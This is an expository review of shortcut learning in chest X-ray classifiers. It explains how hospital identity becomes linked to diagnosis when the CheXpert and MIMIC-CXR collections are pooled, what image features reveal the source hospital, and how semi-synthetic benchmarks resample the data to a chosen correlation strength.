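# Chest X-ray benchmarks with a controlled correlation between hospital and diagnosis

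## How hospital and diagnosis become linked in chest X-ray data

A chest X-ray classifier estimates, from an X-ray image, the probability that a patient has each of several findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large numbers of images, often from only one or two hospitals. Researchers have known since about 2018 that such a network can recognise which hospital an image came from and use that to guess the diagnosis, since some hospitals see more of a given disease than others. To study this failure, several groups have built semi-synthetic benchmarks, which are datasets of real images in which the researchers set the correlation between hospital and diagnosis. They either choose how many images to take from each of two hospitals or stamp artificial marks on the images. The images usually come from two public collections, CheXpert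 from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston.

### How a classifier learns

Each training image x has a known label y, the diagnosis the network must learn to predict (y = 1 for pneumonia, y = 0 for no pneumonia). Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the network as two parts. The backbone, a long chain of layers, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The prediction layer then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a probability. The features are not labeled, so we can't tell directly from a trained network whether one of them tracks fluid in the lung or the make of the scanner.

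Developers seldom train the backbone from scratch. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of seven radiograph collections, starts from networks already trained on ordinary photographs and gives them one output per finding. The usual penalty for each output is the binary cross-entropy, which is −log p if the patient has the finding and −log(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted probability. For a patient with pneumonia, the penalty is 0.11 if the model predicts a probability of 90% and 2.30 if it predicts 10%. An optimiser adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of images to reduce the penalty.

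Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), means choosing the model f with the lowest average penalty ℓ over all n training images:

f* = argmin (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training a model to minimize its average loss assumes that future images will come from the same process as the training images, as Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) point out in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*. Every image counts equally in that average, and any feature that lowers it is as good as any other.

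That leaves room for shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under changed conditions. The word is also used for the feature behind such a rule, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. The common practice of splitting one dataset at random into training and test images repeats the training pattern in the test set, so the test cannot distinguish a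 network that uses shape from one that uses position.

### Where the labels come from

No radiologist looked through hundreds of thousands of images to label them for training. The labels come from the written reports that radiologists had already produced in routine care, by way of software that reads the text. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, built the tool on which most later work relies. It looks at the "impression" section, the radiologist's summary, and works in three stages:

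1. It finds every mention of a finding, using a list of phrases that radiologists compiled.
2. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, with rules that follow the grammar of the sentence. Rules for uncertainty run once before the rules for negation and once after. Without the first pass, "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would count as a denial, because of the word "exclude".
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain; failing that, one negative mention makes it negative. A finding that the report never brings up stays blank.

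Blank labels are very common. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) released the Stanford reports in *CheXpert Plus*, along with a full count of the labels. For pneumonia, 2.70% of images are positive, 8.40% uncertain, 1.26% negative and 87.64% blank. Researchers have to reduce these four categories to two, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues follow a common convention by counting everything except "positive" as negative. Most "healthy" images in a pneumonia experiment are therefore images whose reports don't mention pneumonia, and the patients may well have something else.

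Newer tools include CheXbert, a language model that extracts the same 14 categories, and CheX-GPT, which learned from labels that GPT-4 generated (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*). *Med-AR* (2026) extends the labels of both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR with a large language model. On a sample of 1,000 reports, seven such models agreed closely on most groups of findings (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.79 to 0.98), though they could still share the same mistakes. Rule-based tools are still widely used, according to *ChestPheNoT* (2026). All of these tools make errors, and even a label that matches the report can be wrong about the image.

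### The two collections

CheXpert contains images from Stanford Hospital's inpatient and outpatient centres. MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, identified every patient who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same period, from any part of the hospital. Patients therefore entered the collection through the emergency department, although it includes many intensive-care images and some later papers, including *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), call it intensive-care data.

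| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Stanford, California | Boston, Massachusetts |
| Period | October 2002 to July 2017 | 2011 to 2016 |
| Images | 224,316 | 377,110 |
| Patients | 65,240 | 65,379 |
| Mean age, in years | 63 | 65 |
| Images of women | 41% | 47% |
| Images of White / Asian / Black patients | 78% / 15% / 7% | 77% / 4% / 19% |
| Frontal images with the beam entering from the front | 84% | 58% |

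The rows on age, sex and race describe the large subsets that Glocker and colleagues studied. The last row is from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. A beam that enters from the front usually means the X-ray was taken with a portable machine at the bedside of a patient too ill to go to the X-ray room, so this row roughly indicates how sick the patients were.

These two collections are paired mainly because their label categories match. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran the Stanford labeler and a second rule-based tool, NegBio, to which they gave the Stanford list of phrases. Janizek and colleagues call the matching categories a major advantage because they help to rule out the possibility that a model does poorly at a second hospital because "pneumonia" means something different there.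 Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, add that the two collections have similar distributions of pixel brightness, while two other large collections, from the US National Institutes of Health and from a hospital in Spain, differ more visibly. A network can still tell the two similar collections apart.

### What happens when the images go into one pool

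Write z for the hospital variable, which records the source of each image. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tabulated how often each finding occurs among the frontal images of both hospitals:

| Finding | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.82% | 2.43% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.05% | 12.38% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 20.11% | 15.47% |
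| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 11.83% | 26.01% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 23.18% | 40.28% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lungs) | 4.19% | 9.25% |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other matter) | 4.67% | 6.81% |
| No finding | 34.76% | 8.98% |
| Number of frontal images | 243,000 | 192,000 |

Knowing the hospital doesn't help with diagnosis when all the images come from one hospital, but it does once images from both are pooled. The rates above imply about 16,600 pneumonia images from Boston and 4,700 from Stanford, so Boston supplies 78% of the pooled images with pneumonia but only 55% of those without it. The correlation is reversed for edema, where Stanford supplies 63% of the images with the condition and 40% of those without it. Any trace of the Boston hospital in the pixels is therefore evidence for pneumonia and against edema, even though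 the trace has nothing to do with either disease.

Standard training rewards a model for using the hospital to predict pneumonia. Suppose a shadow in the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without, at both hospitals. The odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the lungs are 0.073 in Boston and 0.025 at Stanford. The shadow raises these odds tenfold, giving probabilities of 42% and 20%. Both are correct in the pooled data, so a model that ignored the hospital would have a higher average loss. Using the hospital becomes a problem when the model is applied at a third hospital, or when the rates at the first two change.

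*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same mechanism in microscope slides of tissue. If one hospital mainly does preventive examinations, most of its slides show healthy tissue, and a model can learn to distinguish between laboratory equipment instead of detecting cancer.

### Four groups and the worst of them

Two hospitals and two label values give four groups of images. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four, and researchers report it alongside the average because a high average can hide poor accuracy in one group. For example, if hospital A has mostly diseased patients and hospital B mostly healthy ones, a model that uses the hospital to predict the diagnosis can have high average accuracy but low accuracy on healthy patients from A and diseased patients from B.

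| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, diseased | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Hospital A, healthy | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Hospital B, diseased | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Hospital B, healthy | 460 | 455 | 99% |
| All images | 1,000 | 937 | 93.7% |

The model misses three out of four sick patients at hospital B, but its average accuracy still looks excellent because these patients are too few to lower it much. Guessing "diseased" for every image from hospital A and "healthy" for every image from hospital B would already give 86% accuracy. The images for which that guess is right (A diseased, B healthy) form the aligned group, and those for which it is wrong form the conflicting group.

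Worst-group accuracy can also be low because a finding is rare, since a model that has seen few diseased images can do badly on them at both hospitals. In the real pool, a model that always answers "no pneumonia" is right for 95% of images but wrong for every patient who has it. Compton and colleagues therefore measured how accuracy changed when they added a second hospital's images to the training data. Using four collections (the two above plus the American and Spanish ones) and nine labels, they trained one model on a single hospital and another on both, then tested each model on both hospitals. Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 combinations, or 43%, even though the added images came from a hospital that was part of the test. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose on the aligned group and fell on the conflicting group. A hospital shortcut would produce this pattern, whereas better use of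 real signs of disease should not make any group worse.

This is good evidence that ordinary pooling can do harm, but much weaker evidence of how strong a link has to be before a model relies on it, because adding a second hospital changes several things at once. The training set grows, and when Compton and colleagues held its size fixed, the share of combinations that got worse rose from 43% to 51%. The findings also differ in difficulty. Pneumonia and cardiomegaly both vary in frequency between hospitals, but extra data nearly always helped with cardiomegaly and often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues plausibly suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a model gains more from using the hospital as a cue. They also removed the link altogether by discarding images from one hospital until the finding was equally common at both. Of the 47 combinations that pooling had made worse,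 45 did better with the balanced pool than with the unbalanced one, though only 33 of those 45 beat training on a single hospital. These experiments test the link only at its natural strength and with no link at all, not at a series of chosen strengths.

### A link that nobody chose

The rates in the table depend on who came to each hospital, what the doctors there wrote, and how researchers later coded the reports. The coding alone can make a large difference. If only positive labels are counted, pneumonia is 2.8 times as frequent in MIMIC-CXR as in CheXpert. If uncertain labels are counted as positive too, the rates are 14.7% and 10.8% of studies, a ratio of about 1.4. Some researchers drop both the uncertain and the blank labels, as *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* does for MIMIC-CXR. Applying that rule to both collections would reverse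 the link, with positives making up 39% of the remaining pneumonia labels in MIMIC-CXR and 68% in CheXpert.

The features that carry the link are even harder to identify. The hospital is known for every image, but hospitals differ in equipment, image processing and patients, and a network may pick up any of these differences. Rafferty and Rajan note that most public collections do not document exposure settings or how the images were processed before release. Chambon and colleagues have since partly filled this gap for Stanford by adding up to 47 fields of technical data per image. Patient information is also incomplete. According to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance type only for patients who were at some point in intensive care, which leaves about 100,000 images without them. Tubes, drains and pacemakers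 all share a single label, "support devices". A researcher who finds that a model fails on one group in such data can often say which hospital is involved, but seldom which feature the model used. They also cannot repeat the experiment with a weaker link unless they build a dataset for that purpose.

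## What in a radiograph reveals its hospital

A model can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the pixels. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a neural network can do this very easily. They collected frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland (112,120 images), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (42,396) and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care (3,807). They shrank every X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels and trained DenseNet-121 to identify its source. DenseNet-121 is a widely used image classifier with about seven million weights, and the version they used had already been trained to classify ordinary photographs.

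| Source | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 22,062 | 22,050 | 99.95% |
| Mount Sinai | 8,388 | 8,386 | 99.98% |
| Indiana | 771 | 737 | 95.59% |

The lower figure for Indiana may simply reflect the small number of Indiana images in the training set.

A second network distinguished between departments of the same hospital. Given portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, it correctly identified all 5,805 from inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. Zech and colleagues later looked through the images and found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. A person could have told the two sets apart at a glance, because the Fujifilm images carried distinctive text and the hospital's archive stored them with the greyscale inverted, so that air looked white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against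 32.8%), so a model trained at one hospital can have a location shortcut too.

### Which parts of the image give it away

To find out where the hospital network got its evidence, Zech and colleagues calculated activation maps for 100 NIH test images. The calculation has four steps:

1. The last convolutional layer of the network divides the image into a grid of 7 × 7 regions. For each region (i, j) it holds a list of activations X, which measure how strongly each learned pattern k is present there.
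2. A classifier of this kind normally combines the 49 regions before it scores the hospitals. For the map, each region gets its own score for each hospital h, from the weights β that the network learned:

   Y(h, i, j) = β₀(h) + Σₖ βₖ(h) · X(k, i, j)

3. The three scores for a region become probabilities that add up to 1:

   P(NIH | i, j) = exp Y(NIH, i, j) / [exp Y(NIH, i, j) + exp Y(Mount Sinai, i, j) + exp Y(Indiana, i, j)]

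4. A region counts as decisive if this probability is at least 95%.

On average, 35.7 of each image's 49 regions were decisive, and the count ranged from 21 to 49.

So many regions were decisive that the map couldn't show which mattered most. A second version subtracted the Mount Sinai and Indiana scores from the NIH score in each region, then subtracted the average over the image. This made the corners stand out, where technicians put a small metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. The tokens differ between hospitals.

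The first map suggests that covering the token would not remove the signal, because most other regions also predict the right hospital. The map is not quite proof, because by the last layer of a deep network, the activations for one region also depend on pixels well outside it. The certainty of a prediction from a region over the lung may partly reflect a token in the corner. Training a network that never sees the corners would be a cleaner test.

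### Cropping the image

Compton and colleagues ran that test on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH images and PadChest, which comes from a hospital in Spain. They cut a square from the centre of each image, enlarged it to the usual input size and trained DenseNet-121 to identify which collection it came from. They used equal numbers of images from each collection, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy. In an easier task, the network only had to distinguish images in the first two collections from images in the last two.

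| Side of the crop, in pixels | Share of the image | Four-way accuracy | Two-way accuracy | Minimum accuracy on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (full image) | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 128 | 33% | 99.4% | 100% | 98.8% |
| 64 | 8% | 97.4% | 100% | 94.8% |
| 32 | 2% | 90.4% | 100% | 80.8% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 79.6% | 100% | 59.2% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 73.0% | 99.6% | 46.0% |

The network identified the right collection in 73.0% of cases from a square of 8 × 8 pixels in the middle of the chest. The square contains no token or text, and hardly any anatomy.

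Most of these figures are of limited use for benchmarks that pair MIMIC-CXR with CheXpert. The two-way results don't apply to that pair, because the two-way task puts both collections in the same group. The four-way results are only indirect evidence, because they average over all four collections. The last column of the table gives the worst case for the pair. If the network made no mistakes on NIH and PadChest images, all its errors would fall on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images, which are half the data, and its accuracy there would be 2a − 1, where a is the four-way accuracy. For the smallest crop this is 46%, no better than guessing between the two hospitals, so the four-way accuracy of 73.0% is compatible with a network that cannot tell them apart. With 32-pixel crops the network can tell them apart, because its accuracy on the pair is about 81% even in the worst case.

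File format may be one reason the two-way task is so easy. The NIH and PadChest images came as PNG files, which keep every pixel value, while CheXpert and the usual version of MIMIC-CXR come as JPEG files, which discard fine detail. File format would not help distinguish CheXpert from MIMIC-CXR. The direction of the beam also differs between the two collections, but it cannot fully explain the results, because Rafferty and Rajan used only X-rays in which the beam entered from the back and their network still identified all four sources almost perfectly.

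### What survives when the image is altered

The most thorough search for the source of the signal is by Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*. They took 100,000 frontal images from each of the same four collections and first tried to remove the trivial differences. They stored all the images as JPEG files at one size, and rescaled the brightness of each image to the same average and spread. Then they trained networks to name the collection from four altered versions of the images:

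- The first version was a crop around the lungs, with black patches over the top corners to hide markers.
- In the second, everything except the lungs, the heart and the large vessels next to them was black.
- The third replaced the X-ray with a map of 14 anatomical regions, drawn by a separate network, so that only the shapes and positions of the regions remained.
- The fourth kept only the outlines of those regions, one pixel wide.

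The scores below are F1 scores for ResNet50, the best of three networks. For each collection, F1 combines the share of its images that the network identified with the share of images the network assigned to it that did come from it.

| Version of the image | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop with corners hidden | 99.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Lungs and heart only | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
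| Map of regions | 86.4 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| Outlines only | 88.0 | 85.2 | 88.6 |

The scores are separate for each collection, so they are much better evidence about CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR than the two-way crop results. A network that often confused the two could not score above 98 on both. Hiding the corners and everything outside the lungs and heart therefore leaves nearly all of the signal intact.

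Further tests narrowed down what the signal consists of. Shrinking the cropped images to 32 × 32 pixels still left an average score of 93.7. Cutting them into patches and shuffling the patches left 97.8, so the layout of the chest is not essential. Shuffling all the individual pixels, which leaves only the mix of grey levels, reduced the score to 62.5, which is still far better than guessing. Randomly changing intensity and sharpness during training, a common way to make networks less sensitive to such details, barely lowered the score, which stayed at 98.3.

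Dack and Dai conclude that pixel intensity and texture drive the effect and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong, since outlines alone gave a score of 88.6. The outlines differ in small ways that together distinguish the datasets. For example, the area outside the mapped anatomy takes up 40% of the average CheXpert image and 35% of the average MIMIC-CXR image. This difference could come from how technicians position patients, how closely they frame the chest, or who the patients are.

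The lungs-only result may partly reflect differences in disease, because edema is about twice as common in CheXpert as in MIMIC-CXR and Dack and Dai did not match the images by diagnosis.

Equipment probably also helps reveal the hospital. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports results for a simple classifier on images from *ReXGradient-160K*, a collection from many institutions. The classifier used features from foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. It identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of images and the institution, out of 37, for 46.6%. These figures are hard to compare because the number of options differs, but they suggest that near-perfect recognition of two or four hospitals would not carry over to dozens, some of which presumably own the same types of machine.

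### Hospital information inside disease models

Researchers trained all the networks described so far to recognise hospitals. A diagnostic model might discard any information that doesn't help with diagnosis. Compton and colleagues tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict something else from a trained model's features without changing the model.

Compton and colleagues probed 90 disease models, one for each combination of nine labels and ten training sets (four single hospitals and six pairs). Each model turned an X-ray into 1,024 features, and a linear probe used these to tell the hospitals apart. They probed diseased and healthy images separately, so the results couldn't come from the disease being more common at one hospital. The probes separated every pair of hospitals almost perfectly, including MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Probes that used the same features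 to detect the disease were only 70–80% accurate. As a check, the researchers repeated the hospital test with images that all came from one hospital, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should.

The information that reveals a radiograph's hospital is spread across many features, so a developer could not remove it by deleting one or two. Compton and colleagues inspected the weights of their probes and found them spread fairly evenly over the whole list of features.

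The probes worked even for hospitals that were not in the model's training data. For instance, a pneumonia model trained only on Stanford images produced features that a probe could use to tell Boston images from NIH images. That model could not have learned that pneumonia is more common in Boston, so a successful probe doesn't prove that a model takes a shortcut. Its features separate the two hospitals because they describe the images in detail, including the details that differ between hospitals.

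### Present is not the same as used

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses the hospital in its diagnosis, because the probe learns its own weights, separate from those of the model's prediction layer. Suppose a model has only two features. The first measures shadow in the lung, and the second is 1 for images with the Boston texture and 0 for images with the Stanford texture. A probe can identify the hospital from the second feature without error, whatever weight the prediction layer gives it. If that weight is 0, the hospital has no effect on the diagnosis, but if it is 1.5, the same shadow produces predicted odds of pneumonia about 4.5 times as high for Boston images as for Stanford images (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5).

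Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) made this argument about race and sex in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, an earlier version of their 2023 paper. They call a successful probe necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member; guessing gives 0.5. Probes on a disease model trained on CheXpert recognised race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. Probes on a network trained only on ordinary photographs did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.79, and even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75.

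Information encoded by a model is a reason for concern. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that models that encoded age more strongly tended to have larger performance gaps between age groups (a correlation of 0.82 for the label "no finding"). This correlation does not show that the encoding caused the gaps, and the paper warns that a model may encode patient characteristics without using them.

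One way to test this is to try removing the hospital information and see whether diagnosis improves. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained a network on unlabeled NIH and CheXpert images and penalised it for features that revealed the source. A probe's accuracy at identifying the source fell from 98.9% to 85.0%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. Pneumonia detection did not reliably improve on the main test set, where the average AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.72 and varied much more between runs. However, this was a poor test of the shortcut because the pneumonia classifier learned from NIH images alone, so the hospital never varied and could not predict the label. The main test set, from a Radiological Society of North America competition, also consists of NIH images, although Bouaziz and Chebouba treat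 it as a separate hospital.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a vision transformer, a newer kind of model that cuts the image into 196 patches and combines them through "attention heads". Each head gives every patch a weight that sets how much it contributes to the next step. One of the 144 heads stood out because it favoured the top-left corner over the lungs in 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays and 79% of 200 NIH images. On an X-ray with letters in that corner, it put 35% of its weight on a single patch there, compared with the 0.5% an even spread would give. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the corner with surrounding texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in the affected images and stayed the same in the rest.

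This is good evidence that the head responds to burnt-in text, but not that the network learned a hospital shortcut, because the head already behaved this way when the network had been trained only on ordinary photographs. To see whether the head affected diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a version of the network trained on CheXpert. Diagnoses changed in 4.9% of the images with the corner effect and 5.2% of those without it. With two more heads switched off, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other parts of the network carry the same information and that ordinary testing cannot detect the shortcut. A simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that the head may respond to the text without this affecting the diagnosis. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changed would have been a more direct test, but they reported only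 the effect on attention.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied a model trained on both X-rays and reports, including those of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They attached 17 probes at successive depths of its image network. Unlike the probes of Compton and colleagues, these predicted disease, and the researchers examined at what depth they became confident. Earlier experiments with artificial marks had suggested that a network detects faint noise across the whole image in its early layers and a distinct object in its later ones.

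Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, fitted the pattern for objects. In NIH images, confidence about pneumothorax stayed low through the first 13 blocks of layers and then rose, mostly for patients who had the condition. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain.

The results for scanners are closer to the hospital problem. PadChest comes from a single hospital with two makes of scanner, and in the training images pneumothorax was about eight times as common on one make as on the other (0.64% against 0.08%). The model's confidence about pneumothorax rose early, at the third block, as expected if it were picking up scanner noise. But the test set had only four pneumothorax cases from one of the scanners, and that scanner's images also carried a letter "R" in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues leave open whether the model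 responded to the noise or the letter. For cardiomegaly, which was about equally common on both scanners, they found no real difference.

None of these methods can replace an experiment that changes the correlation between hospital and diagnosis and measures the effect on the predictions. Zech and colleagues had already run one in 2018, setting the pneumonia rate in each hospital's data.

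## How to resample two hospitals to a chosen correlation

Most experiments since Zech and colleagues' start from the diagnosis instead of the hospital, and choose which hospital supplies the diseased images and which supplies the healthy ones. The correlation strength q is the share of diseased images that come from one hospital, with the same share of healthy images coming from the other. At q = 0.5 the hospital carries no information about the diagnosis, and at q = 1 it fully determines the diagnosis. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert in this way with q = 0.9.

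### The procedure

1. Make the two collections comparable. They need the same labels, the same definition of "healthy" and the same type of image. Researchers usually drop side views, which left Janizek and colleagues with 191,229 images from CheXpert and 249,995 from MIMIC-CXR. File formats should match too. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), which pairs MIMIC-CXR with the NIH collection, converts every image to JPEG so that the format can't become a shortcut.
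2. Divide the patients, not the images, into training, validation and test groups. CheXpert has 3.4 images per patient and MIMIC-CXR has 5.8, so a random split of images would put many patients on both sides, and a network could score well by recognising them. Compton and colleagues assigned 80% of patients to training and 10% to each of the other groups.
3. Fix the share of diseased images, π. This is usually one half. Puli and colleagues discarded healthy images until both labels were equally common.
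4. Choose q, and choose which hospital will supply most of the diseased images.
5. Draw images at random from the training patients to fill four cells, one for each combination of hospital and label.
6. Build the test sets from the test patients in the same way, each with its own value of q.

For N training images, with most of the diseased ones coming from Boston, the cells have the following sizes. The numbers in brackets are for N = 10,000, π = 0.5 and q = 0.9.

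| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | πqN (4,500) | π(1 − q)N (500) |
| Healthy | (1 − π)(1 − q)N (500) | (1 − π)qN (4,500) |

Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, randomly draw a label for each image, then a hospital, which is Boston with probability q if the label is "diseased" and 1 − q if it is "healthy". The exact counts therefore vary, but only slightly. With 5,000 diseased images and q = 0.9, the number from Boston would typically differ from the expected 4,500 by about 21.

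The first step can take considerable work. Zech and colleagues found that the view labels at two of their hospitals were inconsistent, so they sorted about 900 images by hand and trained networks to identify frontal images. The networks classified 289 of 292 test images correctly.

The same procedure works for other pairs of hospitals and for variables other than the hospital. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) combines NIH images with images from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou. The NIH supplies 90% of the pneumonia cases in one training set and 80% in the other, because some training methods require data with more than one strength of correlation. *MIMM-X* (Fay, 2025) resamples CheXpert alone to correlate pleural effusion with patient characteristics such as sex.

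### The model behind the procedure

Puli and colleagues describe all the datasets that this procedure can produce with one formula:

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, y)

Here y is the label, z the hospital, x the image and D the particular dataset, such as the training set or one of the test sets. The factors have the following meanings:

- p(y) is the share of images with each label, which step 3 fixes.
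- p_D(z | y) is the share of each label's images that comes from each hospital. The value of q sets this factor, and it is the only one that differs between datasets.
- p(x | z, y) describes what the images in one cell look like, for example the full range of X-rays from Boston patients with pneumonia.

Any joint distribution of three variables can be written as a product like this. The assumption is that the first and last factors stay the same in every dataset. This is true by construction in a benchmark if researchers draw at random within each cell and from the same pool for training and testing. Puli and colleagues removed Boston images with completely black or white borders, which changed what the Boston images looked like, but in both the training and test data. It is much less certain that the assumption also describes what changes between real hospitals.

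Keeping the images in each cell the same doesn't keep the right diagnosis for an image the same. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x from hospital z shows disease are

odds = [p(y=1) / p(y=0)] × [p_D(z | y=1) / p_D(z | y=0)] × [p(x | z, y=1) / p(x | z, y=0)]

The first ratio is 1 when half the images are diseased. At q = 0.9, the second is 9 for Boston and 1/9 for Stanford. The third is the evidence in the image itself. Suppose again that a lung shadow is ten times as common with pneumonia as without, and that clear lungs are half as common. The correct probabilities of pneumonia are then as follows:

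| Image | Training set (q = 0.9 towards Boston) | Balanced set | Reversed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, shadow | 99% | 91% | 53% |
| Boston, clear lungs | 82% | 33% | 5% |
| Stanford, shadow | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| Stanford, clear lungs | 5% | 33% | 82% |

A model that learned the training set perfectly would diagnose pneumonia in most Boston patients whose lungs look clear. These diagnoses would be accurate on the training set but very inaccurate on the reversed set. Puli and colleagues prove, for an example with normally distributed variables, that the best possible model for one dataset can do worse on another than a model that ignores the input.

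The formula also requires that no cell be empty. If q were 1, every training image would follow the shortcut, so a model that recognised only hospitals would fit the labels as well as one that recognised pneumonia.

### Setting the rate at each hospital instead

Zech and colleagues fixed each hospital's share of the data and varied p(y | z), the rate of disease at each hospital. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of these patients had pneumonia. They also made pneumonia equally common in men and women.

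| Cohort | Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | Share of diseased from NIH | Share of healthy from NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 99% | 47% |
| NIH mild | 9% | 1% | 90% | 48% |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

Two more cohorts swapped the hospitals. The overall rate never changes, so these cohorts fit the formula of Puli and colleagues as well.

If half of all images are diseased and both hospitals contribute equally, the two methods produce the same dataset, and the rate of disease at the first hospital is q. They differ when the disease is rare. With 5% diseased images and q = 0.9 towards Boston, Boston would supply 14% of the data, and 32% of its images would show disease, compared with 0.6% at Stanford. Changing q therefore also changes each hospital's share of the data. Zech and colleagues' method avoids this and is closer to how correlations arise in practice,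 but almost half the healthy images still come from the high-rate hospital. Knowing that an image is healthy therefore gives little information about where it was taken, however extreme the rates are.

### Measures of strength

Other fields measure a link between two yes-or-no variables in other ways. With balanced labels, all of them follow from q:

- The correlation coefficient is 2q − 1, the share of images for which the hospital gives the right diagnosis minus the share for which it gives the wrong one.
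- The mutual information is 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). A balanced yes-or-no diagnosis has one bit of uncertainty, and the mutual information is the part of it that knowing the hospital removes.
- The odds ratio is (q / (1 − q))², the odds of disease at one hospital divided by the odds at the other.

| q | Correlation coefficient | Mutual information (bits) | Odds ratio |
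|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 3.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 9 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 361 |

Gowda and colleagues used all of these strengths except 0.90. Raising the strength from 0.85 to 0.95 multiplies the odds ratio by 11, whereas an equal increase from 0.65 to 0.75 multiplies it by 2.6.

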